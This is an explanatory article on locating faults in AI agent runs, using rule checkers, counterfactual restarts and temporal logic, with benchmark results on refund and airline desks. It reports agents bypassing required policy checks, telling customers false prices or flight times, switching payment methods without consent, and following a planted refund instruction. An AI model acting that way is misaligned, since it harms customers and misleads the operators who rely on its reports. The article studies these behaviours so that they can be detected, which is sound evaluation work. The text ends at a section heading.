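# Locating faults in multi-step agent procedures without a judge model

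## What does it mean to locate a fault in an agent's run?

Fault localisation means finding where a system went wrong, once someone has noticed that it did. In conventional software, the fault is usually in a line of code or a component. In an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, it is usually one of the many actions that led to a bad result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, named the task "automated failure attribution" and published a dataset for it, Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. They used language models to look for the faults, and their best method identified the right step 14.2% of the time. The alternative is to write down the procedure's rules and have an ordinary program check the record of the run against them. Both approaches need a definition of "the step at fault", and researchers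 have defined it in several ways that pick out different steps.

### Agents, traces and rules

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives the request and writes a tool call, which names a tool (a database search, a payment function, a web browser) and gives its arguments. The program around the model executes the call and returns the result to the model, which writes the next call, and so on until it writes a final reply. A run is one attempt at one task, from the request to the final reply. The trace, which many papers call a "trajectory", is the recorded sequence of steps in a run. A step is one entry in the trace, usually a tool call with its arguments and result. Step numbers start from 0, as in the guidelines for Who&When's annotators.

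A specification is the set of rules for carrying out the procedure. A rule checker is a program that checks whether the trace satisfies each rule, and it always gives the same verdict for the same trace. A violation is a rule that the trace does not satisfy. A judge model is a language model used to assess whether a run or a step was correct. Both a rule checker and a judge model can return a whole-run verdict, which is a single pass or fail for the entire run that doesn't show where a fault occurred.

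*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the classic definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure occurs when the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Many errors never affect anything outside the system, so they cause no failure. For an agent, the failure is the bad outcome of the run, such as a wrong payment, and the fault is whatever went wrong on the way to it. Anyone can observe a failure, but as "adjudged or hypothesized" implies, identifying a fault requires a judgment about causes, on which two careful people can disagree.

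Terminology varies across the agent literature. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, reserves "error" for a problematic event at a step and "failure" for the final outcome. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) use "fault" for a defect in the software around the model. They classified 385 such faults from 40 open-source projects and found that the most common root causes were mismatched data formats and drifting software dependencies. These defects are in the code and can spoil many runs, whereas the faults that a trace reveals occur at particular steps of one run.

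### The refund desk

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a small simulated customer-support desk. Each request gives a customer's email address and an order, and asks for a refund. The agent has seven tools: `get_customer`, `lookup_order`, `get_policy`, `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund`, `escalate` and `reply`. Under the written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate if the customer is not eligible, and finish with a reply that contains only claims supported by earlier results. Every argument must be a grounded value, meaning one that appears in the request or an earlier tool result. A correct run takes six steps. Some orders qualify for a full refund, and others for a refund minus a restocking fee of 5,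 10 or 15%. The agent must escalate if the order is expired, non-refundable, already refunded or belongs to someone else.

The desk itself enforces very little of this. Its refund tool checks that the order exists, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no larger than the order total. It does not check eligibility, so an agent that skips the eligibility check and requests a refund still gets one. Mohammadi compares this to a real payments service, which would also issue the refund. The prohibition exists only in the written procedure and in an eight-rule checker that is run on the trace afterwards.

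Mohammadi deliberately made the desk permissive. If the refund tool rejected every unchecked refund, the trace would show a rejected call, and nobody could study a run that breaks a rule and continues. At this desk, an agent can skip the check on an order that deserves a full refund and still pay the right amount and send the same reply as a careful agent. This is a silent fault, a violation that leaves the final outcome correct. The same skipped check becomes a loud fault, one that makes the outcome wrong, when a restocking fee applies and the agent refunds the full price.

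### One run, four answers

The run below is invented but uses the desk's tools and conditions. A customer has placed two orders. The request concerns order A, which cost EUR 200 and carries a 10% restocking fee, so the authorised refund is EUR 180. Order B cost EUR 120 and qualifies for a full refund.

| Step | Tool call | Result | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `get_customer`, email from the request | customer found | nothing |
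| 1 | `lookup_order`, order A | total EUR 200, item code | nothing |
| 2 | `get_policy`, an item code found nowhere earlier | no such item | the agent invented the code |
| 3 | `check_eligibility`, order B | eligible, EUR 120 authorised | wrong order |
| 4 | `issue_refund`, order A, EUR 120 | paid | EUR 60 too little |
| 5 | `reply`: the customer has received everything due on order A | sent | untrue |

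Measured against the procedure, the run first goes wrong at step 2. The item code is not grounded, so the agent has broken a rule there whatever it does next. The first violating step is the earliest step at which some rule is definitely broken. To put this exactly, write P(t) for the trace up to and including step t, and call P(t) a bad prefix for a rule if no continuation of it can satisfy that rule. Then

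first violating step = min { t : P(t) is a bad prefix for at least one rule }.

The word "definitely" excludes requirements that the agent can still meet. After step 2, for example, the agent has not yet read the right policy, but it still can. The lookup for the invented item did no harm, because the eligibility check supplies the authorised amount anyway. Mohammadi inserted this kind of fault into 50 correct runs, and the outcome stayed correct every time.

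People who label traces by eye use a looser version of this idea, because they rely on judgement to identify mistakes, whereas a violation always refers to a written rule. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), two annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They judged every step locally, so a run could contain a mistake and still succeed. Their agreement on which step contained the first mistake reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

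Someone who wants to know why the customer is EUR 60 short will not care much about step 2. The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In the formulation of Zhang and colleagues, Z = 1 stands for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. If τ is the original trace and τ(t) is the trace that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct one, then

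decisive step = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }.

If the agent had checked order A at step 3, the desk would have returned EUR 180, and the agent would have refunded that amount because it paid out the figure it received. Correcting step 4 alone would also have saved the run. Both steps pass the test, so the fault under the definition is the earlier one, step 3.

Whether step 2 is also decisive depends on what is assumed to happen after the correction, and the published definitions differ on this. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which adopts their definition, has the rest of the run "unfold correctly". Taken literally, this makes step 2 decisive, because if the lookup is corrected and everything afterwards goes right, the refund comes out right. The same would be true of any other mistake made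 while success was still possible, so the decisive step would simply be the first mistake. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the later execution "unfold accordingly". Later steps then follow from the correction, but slips unrelated to the corrected step remain. If the mix-up of orders was such a slip, correcting the policy lookup does not prevent the failure, and the decisive step is 3. This reading fits better with Zhang and colleagues' remark that not all mistakes in a run lead to its failure.

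At step 3 the agent could still have put things right by running the eligibility check again, on order A. The point of no return is the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use this as the definition of the failure step in TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. With C(P(t)) for the set of feasible continuations of the trace so far, ⊕ for joining a continuation c to it, and Ω = 0 for a failed task, their formula is

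t* = min { t : Ω(P(t) ⊕ c) = 0 for every c in C(P(t)) }.

In the refund run, this is step 4. Once the desk has paid a refund on order A, it rejects any further refund on that order, and no tool can reverse or increase a payment.

Chen and colleagues conclude that if one agent states an invented fact and a second agent, whose job is to verify facts, lets it through two steps later, the failure belongs to the verifier's step, because the run was recoverable until then. Read strictly, their formula may not place the failure there. Another agent could still notice the invented fact after the verifier misses it, in which case the run has not yet reached the point of no return. The example depends on which agent was responsible for catching the fact, and the formula does not account for responsibility.

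The customer learns of all this at step 5. Liao and colleagues define the final failure step as the one at which the unsuccessful outcome becomes observable, for instance through a wrong final answer, a premature end or an unmet requirement. That step depends on who is looking, since an accountant who compares payments with authorisations would find the discrepancy at step 4. For coding agents, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mechanical criterion: the first step, after the agent's first edit to the code, whose output contains an explicit sign of failure such as a failing test. The condition about the first edit is sensible because an error message can appear before anything has gone wrong with the task itself, as it did at step 2 of the refund run, before anything had gone wrong with the money.

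Four different steps in this run can therefore be called the fault, depending on the definition. Step 2 broke the rules, correcting step 3 would have prevented the loss, step 4 made the loss irreversible, and the customer could see the failure at step 5. A compliance officer checking whether the agent follows the procedure needs step 2, and an engineer trying to prevent the loss needs step 3. A safeguard that delays irreversible actions belongs just before step 4.

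### Steps that never happened

Under all four definitions, the fault is a step in the trace, but an action that the agent left out is not in the trace. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) faces the same problem with videos of people following instructions. A skipped step does not appear in the video, so the method handles omissions separately, by reporting every required step it has not detected. It does this only at the end. Any earlier alert is provisional because the person may still perform the missing step.

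Any step number attached to an omission is therefore a convention, and Mohammadi's testbed needs two. One inserted fault deletes the eligibility check. The refund then moves up to step 3 and gets the label, because it is the step that needed the missing check. Another fault ends the run after the eligibility check, before any refund or escalation. The missing action would have been step 4, which the shortened trace doesn't contain, so the label goes to the last step the agent executed, a correct eligibility check at step 3.

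The difference arises because the deleted check had a deadline inside the run. It had to come before the refund, so the trace becomes a bad prefix once the refund occurs. A refund or escalation that must happen at some point before the run ends has no such deadline, so its omission can be established only when the run ends.

The choice of convention also affects measured accuracy. In five of the fault types, an executed step is at fault. A 14-billion-parameter judge model, prompted to check every step, identified the exact step for all 209 faults of these types that it detected. It also detected 48 early stops, but for 34 of them it gave a step number outside the trace, and these were all scored as misses. Its overall accuracy was therefore lower, at 84.4% of detected faults. Some of those 34 answers may well have been step 4, where the missing action belonged, but the original experiment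 did not store the numbers.

Even whether an omission occurred can depend on a convention. In the refund run above, the agent never read the policy for the item in order A. The video method counts an attempt as observed even when the person does it wrong, so by that standard the agent omitted nothing, because it attempted the lookup at step 2. A checker that requires a successful lookup for the right item would report an omission. It could place the omission at step 2, where the lookup failed, at step 3, where the agent continued anyway, or at the end of the run.

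### Which answers need more than the trace

A rule checker finds the first violating step directly from the trace and the rules. An ordinary program can often also find the step where the failure becomes visible, if someone has defined the signal to look for and the run contains one. Of the 47 failed coding runs that Shen and colleagues analysed for their main agent, 7 had no explicit failure signal.

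The decisive step and the point of no return are counterfactual because they depend on runs that never took place. At the refund desk, the point of no return is still easy to establish because the conditions under which the refund tool works are written in its code. Identifying the decisive step also requires knowledge of the agent. The example stipulates that the mix-up at step 3 was independent of the failed lookup at step 2, but nothing in the trace shows this.

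Human annotators usually avoid this problem by relying on what they observed. *AgentRx* (2026) defines the critical failure step as the earliest failure in the causal chain "from which the agent does not recover". *Failure as a Process* notes that it calls an error unrecoverable when no recovery was observed, even if recovery was possible. In the refund run, this criterion selects step 3, because the agent never went back to check the right order, though it could have.

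A more rigorous approach is to restart the agent from a chosen step, resample its decisions many times, and compare the outcomes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund, looks up the order, decides to refund, pays, and writes a confirmation. The payment only carries out the decision made one step earlier, so that decision is the one to resample. However, restarting from an early, harmless step also resamples every later decision, including the bad one, so the harmless step appears to matter. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome, whereas Who&When chooses the earliest step whose correction changes it. So far, Shah has validated the method on small synthetic models with a known cause.

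Shen and colleagues tested restarts on real coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from open-source projects. They rebuilt the state of the agent's computer at many points in a failed run, restarted the agent repeatedly from each point, and recorded how often it succeeded. The success rate after step t estimates a value V(t), and the drop at that step is V(t−1) − V(t). They define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop, which makes fault a matter of degree rather than yes or no. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 90% of runs from the start, still in 90% after the failed policy lookup (step 2), in 20% after checking the wrong order (step 3), because it occasionally notices the mistake, and never after the payment (step 4). The drops at these steps are then 0, 0.7 and 0.2. They add up to the original 0.9, and most of the loss occurs at step 3.

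For the main agent, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined gradually, with no single step accounting for half of the loss. Measuring one run took 331 restarts on average. Even so, when the researchers simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the exact decisive step in only 28% of trials. They consider the point of no return more reliable. They accept a step as that point once they have 95% confidence, based on the restarts, that the chance of success has fallen below 15%. Chen and colleagues' definition would require trying every continuation, which the researchers do not claim to have done.

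A failed run may also have more than one decisive step. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited the plan or a message at a suspected step, reran the system from there, and found that several different edits could each repair the same failed run. They also reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the official label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several separate attempts within one run, each with its own decisive error. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. The step labels in such a dataset are exact partly because the annotators were instructed to choose one agent and one step even when no mistake was obvious.

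Rule checkers avoid these difficulties by answering the narrower question. A checker that reports every violation, not just the first, would list steps 2, 3 and 4 of the refund run, which include the decisive step. This works because checking eligibility on an order the agent never looked up is against the rules. But in the coding runs of Shen and colleagues, 81% of the decisive steps only read something, often when the agent settled on a wrong diagnosis, and a specification will rarely contain a rule against reading a file.

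## What does a single pass or fail verdict hide?

Most benchmarks for agents give each run a whole-run verdict. In *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used one, the agent serves customers of an airline or an online shop, and a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one correct version and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed. The reward is

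r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action concerns the database and r_output the messages. Each is 0 or 1, so the run passes only if both are right. The agent can look things up in any order, because only its changes to the database count.

A run can pass even though the agent broke the procedure along the way. When a run fails, the verdict does not show which step or component was at fault.

### Runs that pass despite a violation

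Mohammadi classifies a fault at the refund desk as silent if the run still ends with the refund amount or escalation that the case requires, and as loud otherwise. The wording of the reply doesn't count, so the fault is silent if the agent refunds the right amount but then promises a courier who isn't coming. The test set contains 50 runs for each of six inserted faults.

| Inserted fault | Silent or loud |
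|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | silent |
| Requests the policy for an invented item | silent |
| Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | silent if the full price is due, loud if a restocking fee applies |
| Checks eligibility, then refunds more than the authorised amount | loud |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | loud |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | silent |

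A check of the final state would catch all 125 loud faults and pass all 175 silent ones. For four of the six fault types, a judge model that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell a faulty run from a correct one, because the replies are identical.

These proportions reflect Mohammadi's choice of faults, not how often agents commit them. When a 14-billion-parameter model ran the desk 60 times, the rule checker and the outcome check found 13 faulty runs, 3 of them silent. The real number may be higher, because the checker has no rule against a repeated lookup or an invented promise.

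A silent fault matters even when nobody has lost money. An agent that routinely skips the eligibility check would pass every test that used full-price refunds, but would overpay when a restocking fee applied.

A τ-bench run can also pass despite breaking the rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some of the benchmark's tools will carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids, without showing an error. The original *τ-bench* paper acknowledges that a run may earn a reward of 1 without being successful, since the agent might process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The benchmark supports further checks on actions and messages, but according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most tasks leave them out of the main reward.

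### How many successes broke the procedure?

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimated how often this happens, using a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. They then assessed every run on six conditions:

- the agent's actions followed the policy;
- its statements about the policy were accurate;
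- it had really done what it claimed to have done;
- it reported data from the tools correctly;
- it respected the customer's stated wishes;
- it answered every direct question, or explained why it could not.

Each condition gets a 1 or a 0. With U for the benchmark's own verdict and I₁ to I₆ for the conditions, the gated verdict is

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆.

A single 0 therefore turns a success into a failure. The researchers call a run with U = 1 and U′ = 0 a "corrupt success". The last column below shows lost successes as a fraction of original successes.

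| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The gate also changes which model looks better. Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks under the benchmark's verdict but lower after gating. With gating, the share of retail tasks that GPT-5 completed in all four attempts falls from 58% to 24%.

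A judge model, GPT-5, checked all six conditions. The framework allows programs to check the more clear-cut ones, but in this experiment programs only counted things like turns, tool calls and tokens. The corrupt shares are therefore the judge's estimates. To test them, the researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with it on 124. They also confirmed 134 of 150 other violations drawn at random from the judge's reports. These reviews covered only violations that the judge had reported, so they don't measure how many it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and it has the lowest corrupt share. If it missed more violations in its own runs than in others, these reviews would not reveal that.

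The "corrupt" label also covers errors that a rule checker could not find in the tool calls. Policy violations made up 35% of the errors in the flagged airline runs for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 24% for Mistral-Large-3. Most of the other errors concerned what the agent told the customer. In one run, Mistral-Large-3 quoted USD 69 for an upgrade, the customer agreed, and the system charged USD 209. The run passed because the final booking matched the expected one. To catch this error, a checker would have to extract the quoted price from the conversation.

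One of the Kimi-K2-Thinking runs contains faults of both kinds. The agent told the customer that a flight left at 5 pm, but the tool result listed 11 pm. The customer asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate. When the system rejected the certificate, the agent tried a gift card without asking. The gift card matched the benchmark's expected outcome, so the run passed. An ordinary program could catch the unauthorised switch, because the trace contains a rejected call followed by a call with a different payment method, with no customer message in between.

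Two other studies avoid a judge model by checking only whether the agent looked up what it needed before it acted. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) examines runs in which an agent bypasses a required policy check but still reaches the correct outcome. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies this idea in an audit of passing runs. Fixed guard programs determine which lookups the policy requires before each database change, and the audit counts the changes that lacked at least one. On 40 retail tasks, 59 of 170 changes (34.7%) lacked a required lookup when the agent used PolicyGuide, a system meant to guide agents through a policy. With a comparison system, PolicyGuard, the figure was 80 of 169 (47.3%). These are shares of database changes, so they aren't directly comparable with the corrupt shares above, but they show, without relying on a judge model, that violations are common in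 passing runs.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents have enough evidence for their actions. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, keeps a ledger of each fact the agent has obtained, where it came from, and which customer, charge or other item it describes. An amount of USD 49.99 read from charge C1 does not count as evidence for refunding charge C2, even if C2 is for the same amount. A program then compares the ledger with the requirements for each action. Across ten combinations of model and surrounding software, agents acted before the evidence was complete in between 37% and 67% of the runs in which they attempted a single required action. That range includes runs that went wrong in other ways, so it does not give a rate of silent faults. The results do indicate that the trouble lies in acting too early, since nine of the ten combinations succeeded at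 least 93% of the time when agents acted after completing the evidence.

### Failures without a location

When a run fails, the fault may not be the agent's. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive program around the model, the score rose to 95%.

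The program around the model can be at fault too. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe testing their own program one software component, or layer, at a time. Their company, Lumivate, runs an agent that takes food and drink orders. A language model conducts the conversation, but ordinary code does much of the surrounding work, such as matching the customer's words to menu items, screening messages, recalculating prices and deciding when to escalate.

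The developers wrote a group of test cases, which they call a slice, for each layer. A case in the escalation slice, for instance, gives the escalation code a fixed input and compares its decision with the expected one. The baseline has 238 cases in 23 slices. Of these, 225 test individual layers without calling a language model and run in 2.39 seconds, or about 10 milliseconds each. The other 13 are older end-to-end cases that run separately. The layer tests are fast enough to run on every change to the code, whereas one live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. All cases pass at the baseline, and a lower pass rate in any slice blocks the change.

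The developers tested whether the slices locate faults by disabling seven layers, one at a time, and rerunning the suite. The table's failure counts are derived from the published percentages and slice sizes. The last column ranks the disabled layer's own slice by fall in pass rate among the 19 slices that contain cases, with 1 for the largest fall.

| Injected fault | Fall in whole suite (points) | Fall in matching slice (points) | Failed cases in matching slice | Failed cases elsewhere | Rank of matching slice |
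|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | 4.6 | 50.0 | 8 of 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Detects no customer intent | 4.2 | 25.0 | 5 of 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Security scan allows everything | 5.0 | 63.2 | 12 of 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Never rejects out-of-scope requests | 1.7 | 36.4 | 4 of 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not reword requests | 5.9 | 80.0 | 12 of 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Does not split requests into sub-goals | 5.9 | 90.9 | 10 of 11 | 4 | 1 |
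| Recognises no menu items | 26.5 | 95.2 | 20 of 21 | 43 | 2 |

The large falls in the matching slices follow from how the slices were designed. The developers wrote the escalation slice to test escalation, so it was bound to fail once they switched escalation off. They acknowledge this and base their argument on two other results.

The damage mostly stayed in the matching slice. That slice had the largest fall in 5 of the 7 experiments and one of the three largest in all 7. Under the first six faults in the table, which the developers class as local, 51 of the 65 failed cases were in the matching slice. The damage could have spread more widely, because layers use one another's output.

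The menu fault spread because many layers depend on the broken one. Code that cannot recognise menu items cannot check them for allergens or split an order into parts, so nine slices lost cases. An allergen slice with only six cases fell to zero and ranked as worse than the slice for the broken layer, so starting with the worst slice would have led to the wrong layer. The developers treat a wide spread as a sign that the fault is in a foundational layer. But they also call intent detection foundational, and its failure affected only one other slice, so a foundational fault does not always spread widely.

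The other result is what the developers call masking: the six local faults lowered the overall pass rate by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, which they think people could dismiss as noise. Masking depends on a slice's share of the suite, as the developers acknowledge, and that explains much of the result. A layer with 11 of the 238 cases cannot lower the overall rate by more than 4.6 points, even if every case fails. This suite also has no noise. It normally passes every case, so a fall of 1.7 points means that four identifiable tests have failed. Masking is a more serious problem when the overall figure comes from live runs, whose results vary between attempts. But the experiment did not measure live task success, so it does not show how much a whole-run metric would have moved.

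The developers repeated the experiment with a second brand, Starbucks in Singapore, which has a different menu and mix of languages. They wrote 16 new cases across the seven layers. Each fault lowered its matching slice by 50 to 100 points. Six of the seven faults changed no other slice, while the menu fault again affected other slices. With so few cases, the overall rate also fell by 6 to 38 points, so the second experiment supports the finding about location but does not reproduce the masking.

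In an early version of the main experiment, the same unrelated slices failed under every fault because orders placed during one pass of the suite were still there in the next and interfered with the tests that list orders. The developers noticed only when they ran the baseline twice with no fault and got different results. They now start each pass with a fresh copy of the system.

### Layers that nobody tested

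An average over test cases leaves out any layer that has none, and the overall figure can be 100% as a result. In the Lumivate suite, a slice with no cases gets the score null instead:

slice score = passed cases ÷ total cases, if there are any cases; otherwise null.

Four of the 23 slices have a null score: tool choice, memory, personalisation, and recall of the agent's earlier reflections. The developers also flag two more slices because one has only three cases and the other has only one.

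A real incident involved one of these gaps. The agent must not place an order until the customer explicitly confirms it. After a series of fixes to this safeguard, the agent began to ignore real confirmations, and in about half of the conversations from the affected period, a customer's "confirm" produced no order. The overall signal from the live judge model hardly changed, and people found the problem by reading transcripts. The layer tests would have missed it too, because the relevant rule belongs to the slice for choosing tools, which had no cases. That slice's null score did at least show that the suite didn't test it.

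Zhang, Wang and Lei present the incident as the kind of failure that an aggregate number conceals, but their companion study, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), points to a different cause. In one batch of 100 conversations, the agent's automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed assertion, and it was not connected to the judge's quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with confirmations or the shopping cart. The judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its only other options were intent and personalisation. None led to a failing verdict, so the system discarded the information it had about where the agent went wrong when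 it reduced each conversation to a pass or fail.

The evidence that layer tests can locate real faults is still thin. Zhang, Wang and Lei tested their own product with faults they chose themselves, each of which disabled a layer's function. A subtler fault might cause few cases to fail, or none. When they restored two real bugs from the product's history, no slice's results changed, because no case covered the behaviour in question. They report both as negative results and say that a proper test would need faults discovered after the slices were fixed. They also note that a passing slice shows only that a layer still behaves as it did at the baseline, which could be wrong. The method cannot test what the language model writes, since the tests never call the model.

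### When is a whole-run verdict enough?

Whole-run verdicts have two advantages. Checking the final state requires only a target for each task, without a machine-readable version of the procedure. It also measures whether the user got the result they wanted. Zhang, Wang and Lei keep end-to-end success as the measure that matters to users and recommend layer tests for development.

The most important advantage is tolerance of different routes. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. For the refund desk, Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that required the exact order of calls in a model run. The rule flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the ordinary checker had passed.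 In 10 of those 27, the agent had made all the required calls in the right order but had also made extra ones.

This is an argument against rigid sequences, which a rule checker does not need. In SafeActBench, an agent can gather evidence by any route and carry out independent actions in any order, as long as it gathers the evidence for each action before taking it. Some requirements about order are still worth keeping, because in the other 17 runs that Mohammadi's extra rule flagged, the agent escalated the case without ever checking eligibility.

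A whole-run verdict can also fail a good result, because a final-state check accepts any sequence of steps but only the end states its designers expected. In one of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues analysed, the customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy made non-refundable. The agent refused, then offered to book a new flight, which the policy allowed, and the customer agreed. The run passed only because the simulated conversation ended before the agent could make the booking. The benchmark expected an unchanged database, so the run would have failed if the agent had booked the flight. Anthropic reports a similar case in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the task, despite reaching what the company considered a better solution for the customer.

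A whole-run verdict is enough when only the result matters and the test captures it fully. It can also be enough when the tools enforce the procedure. Neither condition holds at a service desk where the tools don't enforce the rules and the company cares whether its staff follow them. Anthropic's example of a test for a refund agent checks both the final state and whether the agent verified the customer's identity. For many coding tasks, by contrast, any route to a working program is acceptable, so a good set of tests is enough until one fails and someone has to find out why.

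## How does a rule checker find the first step that breaks a rule?

A rule checker reads the trace in order, stores the facts that its rules depend on, and reports a violation at the step where a rule can no longer hold, whatever the agent does next. Mohammadi's checker for the refund desk does this with eight rules specific to that procedure. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, extends the method to other procedures.

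### The refund desk's eight rules

The checker goes through the steps once, building a pool of grounded values. The pool starts with the email address and order number from the request. After each successful call, the checker adds every value in the result. It adds nothing after a failed call, so an invented item code stays ungrounded even if the error message repeats it.

Each of the eight rules excludes one kind of violation:

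| Violation | When it is certain |
|---|---|
| An argument matches nothing in the pool | at the call |
| Eligibility check on an order that the agent never looked up | at the check |
| Refund with no passing eligibility check on record | at the refund |
| Refund that differs from the authorised amount by EUR 0.01 or more | at the refund |
| Refund on an order that belongs to someone other than the verified customer | at the refund |
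| Refund on an order that already had one | at the refund |
| No reply, several replies, or a reply before the last step | at the first call after a reply, or at the end of the run if there is no reply |
| Neither a refund nor an escalation | at the end of the run |

The grounding rule covers email addresses, order numbers, item codes and refund amounts, but not the wording of a reply or the reason for an escalation. If the checker finds several violations, it reports the earliest one, using a fixed priority among the rules to break ties within a step.

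Order B from the earlier example cost EUR 120 and qualifies for a full refund. Suppose the agent receives a refund request for this order and skips the eligibility check.

| Step | Tool call | Added to the pool | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `get_customer`, email from the request | customer's details | none |
| 1 | `lookup_order`, order B | total of EUR 120, item code, owner | none |
| 2 | `get_policy`, item code from step 1 | refund window | none |
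| 3 | `issue_refund`, order B, EUR 120 | details of the payment | no eligibility check |
| 4 | `reply` | nothing relevant | none |

At step 3, both arguments are grounded, because the order number came from the request and the amount came from the order lookup. The order belongs to the verified customer and has not been refunded before. The checker can't compare EUR 120 with an authorised amount, because the agent never requested one. It reports a skipped precondition at step 3 because there is no passing eligibility check on record.

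The report would be the same if the agent skipped the check on order A and refunded the full EUR 200. Order A carries a 10% restocking fee, so the customer would receive EUR 20 too much. The checker couldn't detect the overpayment, because the correct figure of EUR 180 would have come from the skipped check. If the agent had instead calculated EUR 180 itself, it would have paid the right amount but broken two rules at step 3, by skipping the check and by using a figure that appears nowhere in the request or the earlier results. The checker would report whichever violation ranks higher in its fixed priority.

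The pool stores values without recording what they mean. Taken literally, the grounding rule would accept a refund of EUR 30 if the policy gave customers 30 days to return an item. The other refund rules would have to catch that mistake.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Mohammadi's rules are part of a program for one desk. With temporal logic, a developer instead writes each rule as a formula, and general-purpose software turns the formula into a monitor, a program that checks traces against it. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 for reasoning about programs that may run forever. An agent's run ends, so work on agents often uses a version for finite traces, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2013.

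The formulas combine basic facts, each of which is true or false at a given step. For example, *refund* is true at a step where the agent issues a refund. The operators below relate facts at different steps.

| Operator | Symbol | Holds at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| always | G p | p holds at step i and at every later step |
| eventually | F p | p holds at step i or at some later step |
| until | p U q | q holds at some step k, where k ≥ i, and p holds at every step from i up to k − 1 |
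| next | X p | there is a step i + 1, and p holds there |
| previously | O p | p holds at some step before i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The four forward-looking operators follow the definitions in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026). The backward-looking operator matches the "at some earlier point" operator in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks whether agents follow the written instructions in their add-on "skills".

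Three of the desk's rules then become short formulas. Here ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and → "implies", and *check* stands for a passing eligibility check.

| Name | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rule | every refund comes after a passing eligibility check | G (refund → O check) |
| Settlement rule | the agent issues a refund or escalates at some point | F (refund ∨ escalate) |
| Reply rule | the agent replies exactly once, at the last step | F reply ∧ G (reply → ¬X true) |

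The reply rule relies on the trace being finite. "X true" holds at every step that has a next step, so "¬X true" holds only at the last step. A trace with two replies breaks the rule because the first reply is not at the last step.

A rule about order does not need an operator that looks back. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write a similar rule as

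(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund,

which means that there is no refund until a check has occurred, or no refund at all. At a desk where each step contains one call, this is equivalent to the refund rule above.

### The shortest bad prefix

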